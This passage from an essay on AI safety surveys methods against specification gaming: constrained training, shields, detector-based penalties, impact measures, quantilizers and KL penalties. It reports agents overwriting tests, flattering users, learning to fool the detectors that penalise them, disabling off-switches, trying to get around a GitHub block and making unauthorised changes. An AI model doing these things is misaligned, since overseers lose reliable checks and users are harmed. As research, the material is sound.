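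On the worst 5 percent of test cases, the average constraint loss was 0.32 with a fixed penalty, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.09 with per-example limits. Making the average limit stricter didn't fix this. In a separate task about ranking search results, stricter averages and larger fixed penalties both left the biggest violations about as common as before, because a single penalty weight is too high for easy examples and too low for hard ones.

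Per-example limits also reduced helpfulness less than the other methods did. The model refused every unsafe prompt in a held-out set, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent, compared with 9 percent for the other methods at the same refusal rate. These results are encouraging, but the limits apply only to the training examples, so they don't guarantee good behaviour on new prompts.

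For an agent that acts over many steps, the equivalent is a cap on each episode's cost. A designer can enforce the cap by ending the episode when the agent reaches it, and Osei points out that this guarantees the limit in every episode, not just on average. The agent can still commit violations up to the cap, so the cap offers little protection if the first violation is disastrous.

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. *Shielding* lets the agent choose, then replaces any forbidden choice with a permitted action. An algorithm by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues for problems such as robot navigation is similar to shielding. One version moves each selected action to a point within the set of actions that satisfy the constraints.

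Language models can also be masked, through a method called constrained decoding. As a model writes a program, separate software rules out any next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the programming language's rules. Kim (2026) notes in *Constraint-Aware Training* that ordinary training unnecessarily teaches the model to avoid tokens that this software would reject anyway. Kim's alternative omits this teaching, and in a synthetic experiment it produced better predictions for the same model size and amount of data. But a model trained this way presumably depends on its mask, and could behave worse than an ordinary model if someone removed it.

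Penalties change only the agent's incentives, as do limits that apply on average. Masks and shields restrict what the agent can do, but they block only the actions on their list, as did the GitHub block that Qwen's agents tried to get around.

### A car that should stay on the road

Girgis and colleagues also compared several of these approaches on a harder problem, in which a model with 3 billion parameters plans a route for a simulated car. They limited three kinds of violation: collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. They aimed for compliance with each limit in 99 percent of scenes.

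| Training | Stays on drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress along route | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 95.3% | 83.6% | 0.651 |
| Fixed, equal weights | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.4% | 0.490 |
| Any violation scores zero | 80.0% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 0.612 |
| Adjustable multipliers | 92.8% | 95.7% | 79.6% | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the car made more progress but left the road more often than before training. The adjustable multipliers gave the best overall result but missed all three targets, although compliance with driving direction came very close at 98.9 percent. They also reduced the car's progress by 4 points. On synthetic scenes that test how the car recovers from mistakes, compliance with the drivable area was only 83.0 percent, so a limit that nearly holds in familiar conditions may not hold elsewhere.

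Scoring every violation as zero worked surprisingly badly. Girgis and colleagues explain that one violation removes the whole reward, so the model gets little information about how to improve. Declaring bad solutions invalid, as Google suggests, may therefore work better for searching through finished programs than for training a model.

Even the adjustable version depends on when the algorithm rescales scores. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and rescales their scores to a common spread. If the algorithm adds the reward and the weighted penalties before rescaling, changing one penalty's weight also changes the influence of everything else. In the driving experiment, the drivable-area constraint had almost the maximum weight with this ordering, and the car still missed its target. Rescaling the reward and each penalty separately before adding them worked better.

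The same approach can limit the gaming of a crude proxy. In an experiment with school-level maths problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7 percent of problems right, with answers averaging 257 tokens. When trained with a rival method for balancing several rewards, the model averaged 127 tokens per answer but got only 76.8 percent right.

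### Penalising gaming directly

A designer can also penalize gaming itself, if something can detect it. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They built two environments. In one, the model solves programming problems but can overwrite the tests. In the other, it answers medical questions and receives partial reward for being sycophantic.

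The abstract lists three kinds of mitigation: penalising answers flagged as gaming, giving them negative reward, and inoculation prompting, which means asking the model to exploit the loophole during training and dropping the request afterwards. The first two sound almost identical. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier write-up of the coding experiments, distinguishes more clearly between a *penalty*, which subtracts reward from a flagged answer, and *screening*, which leaves the flagged answer out of training.

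In the coding environment, the model gamed 0.09 percent of problems before training and 79 percent after training with no intervention. With a perfectly accurate detector, the penalty reduced this to about 0 percent and screening to 0.9 percent. Both also produced models that programmed slightly better than one trained in an environment without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because the model sometimes gave a correct answer while also trying to replace the tests. Those answers stayed in training, and such attempts became more frequent. Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, and its results varied widely between runs.

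Real detectors make mistakes, which changes how large a penalty has to be. The same team worked through the numbers in a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). A passing answer earns 3, code that compiles earns another 0.5, and a flagged answer loses 3. If the detector is right 90 percent of the time, gaming earns an average of

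$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

An honest model that solves 35 percent of problems, and that the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of the time, earns

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honest work earns slightly more than gaming here. By the same calculation, a model that solves only 20 percent of problems, as this one did at the start, earns 0.8 from either honest work or gaming. A penalty that is big enough on easy problems can therefore be too small on hard ones. Even without a penalty, only 60 percent of training runs on easier problems ended in gaming, compared with all the runs on hard ones.

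Raising the penalty has its own dangers. Wong and colleagues found that small or infrequent penalties did not stop gaming at all. When they doubled the penalty and scaled it to the detector's score, the models in 40 percent of runs learned little except how to avoid the detector's penalty, and ended up giving only wrong answers.

### Is the cost function a second flawed objective?

The main objection to constrained training is that the cost function is also a specification, so it too can be incomplete or gamed. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example has a second exploit that earns 9 and that the cost function doesn't count. After one round, the penalty reduces the net reward for editing the tests to 8.2, so the agent switches to the second exploit. Its measured cost drops to zero and the penalty begins to fall. In the training record, the agent appears to meet its constraint, even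 though it is still gaming every episode.

The follow-up by Wong and colleagues shows that agents can game a cost function as well as evade it. They used two realistic detectors, a language-model judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity). Neither had much effect when used as a simple penalty, and most runs still ended in gaming. The model learned to produce answers that the detectors misjudged. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and that of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same answers.

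Accuracy measured before training poorly predicted which detectors would remain effective during it. Simulated detectors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, with errors placed at random, did as well as or better than real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, but a real detector's errors do, and training selects the answers that benefit from them.

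The objection also applies to masking if another model decides what to mask. *SafeMCP* (2026) trains a filter to predict which of an agent's tools could cause harm later and remove them. The filter learns from its own reward, which gives partial credit for a nearly correct list. Any dangerous tool it misses stays available to the agent.

A good reply to the objection is that people can often name a harm much more easily than they can describe everything they want. For example, someone can write a rule against running people over without first defining good driving. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) say in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that constraints are the best way to capture unsafe behaviour.

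In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target and write the solution in one file, while a second file checked it. A model could cheat by changing the problem or the checker. The researchers could penalize this tampering without knowing whether an answer was correct, because comparing the files before and after was enough to detect it.

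In a model that had already learned to game from its earlier training data, the penalties pushed gaming below 20 percent while genuine performance kept improving. Larger penalties worked better. They also helped on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training environment, where the largest penalty cut gaming from 38 to 15 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Gaming there usually meant copying expected answers into the code, which comparing files would not detect, so the penalty seems to have weakened a more general tendency to game. The penalty worked even though a gamed answer still received a higher reward than a failed one. Removing the examples of gaming from the earlier training data worked better still, with gaming near zero and the best genuine performance of any method tested.

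*Countdown-Code* is a favourable case because gaming in that environment always involves tampering with a file. In general, the reply is right when designers can name the harm, a simple check can recognise it, and honest work doesn't require it. The detectors in the two studies by Wong and colleagues fit this pattern. In the first study, a penalty based on a probe that had learned from examples of the actual exploit prevented gaming in all three runs. In the follow-up, a probe that had learned from other data mostly failed, while one trained on the exploit again suppressed it. (The follow-up also trained its models for twice as long, which gave them more time to find weaknesses.)

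The objection is right when gaming looks like honest work. No fixed check separates a sycophantic medical answer from one that agrees with the patient because the patient is right. As with political cost in the COVID simulation, the cost function then needs much of the knowledge that a good objective would need. That knowledge can sometimes be supplied. In a third environment, where the model padded biographies with invented facts, an improved judge cut gaming by 86 points, while an improved probe cut it by only 9. But a judge that can tell true facts from false ones is compensating for the original reward, which gave too little weight to truth.

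*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* limits how far training can change a model's predictions about the prompt, without using a detector. It reports gaming in under 3 percent of cases, compared with as much as 100 percent under ordinary training.

The severity of the harm matters as much as how easy it is to describe. A penalty or an average limit is reasonable for something a designer can tolerate occasionally, such as an untidy answer or a slow route. Neither is suitable for something that mustn't happen even once, because the agent can still do it even if the cost function is perfect.

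## Can an agent be limited by its effects instead of its actions?

A cost function covers only the harms its designer thought to name. An *impact measure* is meant to remove the need to name them. The agent can still take any action, but it loses reward according to how much it changes the world, whatever the change is. A robot carrying a box across a room would then avoid breaking a vase, even though nobody had mentioned vases.

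Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why limiting an agent's effects might work. A complete reward has one part about the task and another about everything else in the environment. Designers usually know the task well, but the second part is open-ended. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty for large changes can roughly substitute for the second part.

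Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where r is the task reward, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to an absolute ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. The few seconds that a robot saves by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for the vase.

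### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase to a customer, who will take it home, while the agent has some unrelated job in the same room. Once the customer leaves with the vase, the world has departed from its starting state for good, and the agent incurs a penalty for it. The agent can avoid this by taking the vase off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. (In their version, the belt carries sushi to a hungry diner.)

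The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In this baseline the customer receives the vase, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose there is no customer, the vase will smash at the end of the belt, and the agent's job is to rescue it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to smash, a behavior called *offsetting*.

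The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward for the rescue. After that, the vase is also safe in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulations, called *rollouts*, of what would happen if the agent did nothing further, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline.

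Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. A good baseline would let an agent undo the by-products of its work but not the results, and none of these three baselines does that. Inaction can also be a bad standard. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it.

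### Measuring the deviation

One simple measure of an agent's effects, *unreachability*, is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

*Relative reachability* instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, and takes the average:

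$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

S is the set of all states, and R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't.

A room with two vases, each intact or broken, and a robot that can stand in either of two places has eight possible states. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all eight, since it can break a vase later. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, for a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking both leaves two, for a penalty of 0.75. Walking across the room has no penalty because it doesn't change the number of reachable states.

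The example also shows a weakness in the penalty. Breaking k vases incurs a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about being able to reach. That would help, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward that the agent could earn on that goal if it took action a now. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the new reward is

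$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a shortcut through a vase earns a task reward of 1 and a detour earns 0.9. These are invented Q-values for three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the vase | 8 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Reach the charger | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
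| Collect fragments | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The shortcut changes the Q-values by 8 + 0 + 4 = 12 and the detour changes them by 1. The Q-values for doing nothing total 15. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.67 × 12/15 = 0.46 and the detour is worth 0.86, so the agent takes the detour.

A third of the shortcut's penalty comes from an *improvement* in the agent's ability to collect fragments. Turner and colleagues penalize improvements to discourage agents from preventing their own shutdown. An agent can't pursue any goal once it is off, so disabling its off-switch improves its prospects on nearly every goal, and a penalty for losses alone would allow that.

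Random goals can work because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint or a wrecked machine interferes with most goals someone might have in a factory, probably including what the designer really wanted.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and deviation measures in three tiny simulated worlds. The table shows the results for discounted relative reachability, which gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.

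| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Avoids wedging a box in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline, because any push was irreversible. An agent with no penalty scored 0 in the box world, 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, with 1 the best possible score in each. So in the sushi and vase worlds, the experiment mostly shows bad penalties creating problems that hardly existed without them. The researchers also tried eight values of β for each penalty in each world and kept the one with the best true performance, which a designer who can't measure the true objective couldn't do.

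Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, one with an off-switch. The full version passed all five tests, relative reachability with an inaction baseline passed three, and an ordinary agent passed two. Changing one design choice could make the method fail. With the inaction baseline, the agent put a vase back on a conveyor belt, and with a penalty only for losses, it disabled the off-switch. In the gridworld where a crate could get stuck in a corner, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent that.

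The agent never finished the task when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which every auxiliary goal was worth 0. The fraction in the formula was then exactly 1, so finishing earned 1 − λ, which is negative for any λ above 1.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It never sees the side-effect score, which measures damage to the green patterns nearby. Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple impact measure, a penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. Both results below are percentages of the maximum.

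| Task | Penalty per cell | Performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| Create patterns | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| Create patterns | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| Remove patterns | 2 | 53% | 10% |

Those levels stay still unless the agent acts. Other levels contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. When the agent had to remove patterns from these levels, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 9 to 91 percent, because the agent destroyed new growth to bring the board closer to its starting state. In a navigation task, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of levels the agent completed from 64 to 6.7 percent and didn't reduce the damage.

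In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that had learned to compress images of the board into one number. They compared this agent with one that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
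|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

One nearly arbitrary goal did surprisingly well. But the simple per-cell penalty caused less damage on two of the still tasks, with somewhat less reward, and it failed badly only with spawners. Using more than two auxiliary goals gave poor results, which the researchers couldn't explain. Large values of λ made the agent stop moving. The main tests used the same levels as training.

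### Low impact for a very capable AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a measure that would hold for a system far more powerful than any of these. Their AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where u is the task, R is the impact and μ is a weight. They put an upper limit on u, so that no success at the task can justify unlimited impact. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that a real possibility, the start signal passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means that the signal arrives, and ¬X means that it doesn't.

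Every action eventually moves some atoms, so they compare coarse descriptions of the world. Each description lists the values of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

where V_w is the list of values in world w. Using probabilities excuses accidents. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a tied election, the result may be different, but each candidate's chance was 50 percent with or without the AI, so the impact is zero. An AI that campaigned and raised one candidate's chance to 90 percent would have an impact of 0.4, if the winner were the only quantity on the list.

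Read literally, this formula gets weaker as the list gets longer. Add twenty unrelated coin flips, and every complete description becomes about a million times less probable, so the same campaign has an impact of about 0.0000004. Adding up the differences over all descriptions, instead of taking the largest, would repair this. (Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer versions of the formula could work.)

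An AI with no impact is useless, so they also suggest ways to let the wanted effect through. In one, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each AI considers only worlds where the other is off. The laser would miss in those worlds whatever coordinate the AI gave, so the AI can give the right one and still count as low-impact. When both do this, the laser deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can move around and see that the other is running.

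### Change isn't the same as harm

Whether a change counts as large depends on how the designer describes the world. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. No penalty weight solves this, because a high weight would shut down the plant and a low one would risk releasing the poison.

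Attainable utility partly solves this, because the designer can choose auxiliary goals that poison would obstruct, such as keeping fish alive. But the designer is then listing things to protect again. The remaining advantage is that a rough list of goals can protect many things that aren't on it.

Chaotic environments also cause a problem for measures that compare exact states. If just moving around changes next month's weather, such a measure will rate every action's effect as enormous. Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities is a sensible way to address this, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

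The penalties also discourage improvements that nobody asked for. An AI that discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would have a reason not to use it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender had the same problem when it couldn't change the attributes its proxy left out.

A designer might start with a very high penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of useful penalties may be tiny. A million small reductions could leave the agent doing nothing, and the next could take it straight to dangerous behaviour. Results from SafeLife are mildly reassuring. In one set of tests, Turner and colleagues' default settings kept 98 percent of the reward with just over half the side effects, though they had tuned those settings on that type of level.

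### Small steps, many agents and gamed penalties

Splitting a harm into small steps doesn't necessarily avoid the penalty. If nothing changes unless the agent acts, the losses on each auxiliary goal add up to at least the total loss. Gains are easier to hide from the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on, with γ at 0.996. If the agent disables its off-switch now, the goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, the goal is still worth 249, because this value is calculated on the assumption that the agent can disable the switch on the next step. The difference is 1, although the agent is actually choosing between running forever and shutting down.

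Turner and colleagues discuss only the switch, but the same arithmetic applies to any gain that the agent could make just as well one step later, such as copying a password. If auxiliary rewards are never negative, each such gain adds at most 0.4 percent to what the agent could attain by waiting. With λ at 0.67, the total penalty for a hundred of these steps is at most 0.27. Rollouts solve the problem for the switch because the chance to disable it soon passes, but they don't help when an opportunity stays open.

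Several agents can also do together what none would do alone, as the agents in the ExploitGym incident did. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch and warn that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

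An impact penalty is itself a proxy, and agents have gamed it by putting the rescued vase back on the belt and by destroying new growth in SafeLife. Better baselines have removed the known examples. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, designed so that the agent has no incentive to interfere, but it leaves environments with randomness to later work. Krakovna and colleagues say there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered. A very capable AI might also alter the predictions it uses to calculate its impact.

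### Language-model agents

Very few researchers have trained language-model agents with impact penalties. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' harmful or irreversible actions at evaluation time.

Those evaluations do show a need to limit agents' effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, since superseded, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent changed something without authorisation, for example by commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked it to answer a customer. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. Among successful runs on clear requests, the rate was 4.1 percent. Telling agents to confirm before acting cut violations by 52 to 71 percent in three models,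 but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. The test relies on a list of permitted changes for each task, and impact measures are supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the same pattern in coding agents "harmful success" and points out that a finished task can reassure users who would otherwise look for damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined incidents users reported on GitHub and found that the vast majority of severe incidents involved tasks that change a system's state.

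The method most similar to attainable utility preservation comes from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). Several weaker models score each action that an agent proposes, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a safe default. The penalty weight rises after a bad outcome and falls otherwise. In a test where some of a coding agent's patches contained deliberate flaws, the method reduced the share of flawed patches it accepted from 55 to 5 percent. The share of bugs fixed also fell, from 29 to 14.3 percent, only slightly above the 12 percent from always choosing the default. Because the penalty depends on the weaker models' scores rather than on what the agent could still achieve after acting, the results provide little evidence about impact measures proper. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling an average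 rate is a poor defence against rare catastrophes.

### Less gaming or less damage?

Many exploits barely change the world. The CoastRunners boat could have stopped circling and finished the race at any time, and the robot hand could have moved away from the camera, so an impact penalty would do nothing about either exploit. It could even make it more attractive for a coding agent to write a special case for one test, because that changes a few easily reversed lines, while an honest repair might change hundreds.

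The penalties should reduce gaming when the exploit is destructive or hard to undo, such as wiping a database to make an error disappear. They may also deter an agent from disabling its off-switch. Seizing resources to tamper with a scorer should in principle count as a large impact, but a measure that compares single steps could miss it.

Impact measures mainly limit the damage from gaming. Turner and colleagues designed theirs for this purpose. They expect the first reward function to be wrong, and want the designer to be able to correct it before the agent has broken anything important. That plan depends on somebody noticing the mistake, which may be hard when the exploit has little impact.

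## Does limiting how hard an agent optimises prevent gaming?

An impact penalty may not prevent an exploit that barely changes the world, but an agent might never reach that exploit if it stops short of the highest proxy scores. *Mild optimisation* covers designs that leave the agent all its actions but limit how far it goes in pursuit of a high score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases these designs on the intuition that finding an exploit takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour, though this isn't always true. In Osei's cleaning world, covering dirt takes one action and delivering it takes many, so a limit on search could rule out delivering it first.

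### Settling for good enough

The simplest version is *satisficing*, in which the agent accepts any option whose proxy score meets a threshold. The earlier options, written as (proxy score, true value), were (5, 5), (4, 4) and (9, 0). With a threshold of 4, all three are acceptable. An agent that picks among them at random chooses (9, 0) a third of the time, and one that considers the highest scores first chooses it every time.

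Raising a satisficer's threshold doesn't help if errors are heavy-tailed, because a very demanding threshold leaves the agent with options that are no better than average. This follows from Kwa and colleagues' model of selection above a threshold, which they note could also describe a satisficer that picks acceptable actions at random.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes another objection, that building a maximiser can be a very effective way to satisfice. An agent whose goal is to earn at least $1,000 could write a program that earns as much as possible and leave it running.

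### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* replaces the threshold with a fraction. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person doing the same job, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from it at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted source. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the source might take.

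Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cutoff have a Q of zero. The remaining probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer multiplies them by 1/q to make them add up to 1. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets less.) Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

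$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

With q = 0.1 and an expected harm of 0.001 under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. Suppose a person might choose any of 1,000 plans with equal probability, and the only disastrous one has the highest proxy score. A maximiser always picks the disastrous plan, while the quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 and so has a 1 percent chance of picking it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

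The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, or why. No other rule with the same protection achieves a higher proxy score. All the harm could come from whichever action the agent favours most relative to the base distribution, so a rule that guarantees at most ten times the base distribution's expected harm can't make any action more than ten times as likely. The highest-scoring way to stay within that cap is to sample only from the top tenth of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score, as a 0.1-quantilizer does. A common alternative, drawing ten actions from the base distribution and keeping the best, obeys the same cap. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75.

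The protection reduces capability when the proxy is good. In the earlier example with 1,000 random options and normal errors, a maximiser's pick had an expected true value of 2.29, while a 0.1-quantilizer's pick would average about 1.24.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrate one. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the proxy can underrate actions by up to c, the guaranteed performance falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 9c when q is 0.1. A person's unmeasured good deeds can offset their unmeasured harms on average, but the quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the good deeds. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

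Carey also trained agents on three games using human demonstrations and a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely.

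Quantilizers beat the maximiser on the true objective in all three games. But they did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, and in Hopper only the most selective quantilizer (q = 0.01) did substantially better than imitation. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" overstates the results if imitation counts as a baseline.

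The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes five independent choices, each action can become ten times as likely as under imitation, so a particular sequence of five can become 100,000 times as likely. If imitation would lead to a disaster with probability 0.001, the bound on that probability rises to 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the overall factor at ten would require a q of about 0.63 for each choice, which is only slightly more selective than imitation.

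The bound grows this quickly only if the harm depends on the whole sequence, as when five harmless-looking steps together disable a safeguard. If each step does separate harm, the harms add up instead of multiplying, and the total stays within a factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to long tasks. A designer could also apply a quantilizer to whole plans, but would then need a trusted distribution over them.

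### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the reference π₀:

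$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

If U(x) is the proxy score of output x and λ is the penalty weight, the best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(U(x)/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose that 1 percent of the reference policy's outputs use an exploit that scores 5, and the rest are honest and score 0. With λ = 2, the trained policy uses the exploit 11 percent of the time. If the exploit scores 10 instead, this rises to 60 percent. A 0.1-quantilizer uses it 10 percent of the time in both cases. A KL penalty therefore puts no fixed cap on how much more common an exploit can become.

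Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before the true objective suffers. Human ratings were expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning followed

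$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{RL} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the formula for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and loses all its gains at twice that distance. Under the one for reinforcement learning, the gains disappear at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters was no worse affected than one with 1.2 billion. The two policies peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

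The KL penalty had little benefit beyond that of stopping training early. At any given distance from the reference policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work found the same pattern in other systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that performance grows roughly as

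$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence. Beyond a certain point, a larger K therefore brings no benefit without more data, and the amount of data needed grows very quickly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million only doubles log M.

### Measuring distance by where the agent ends up

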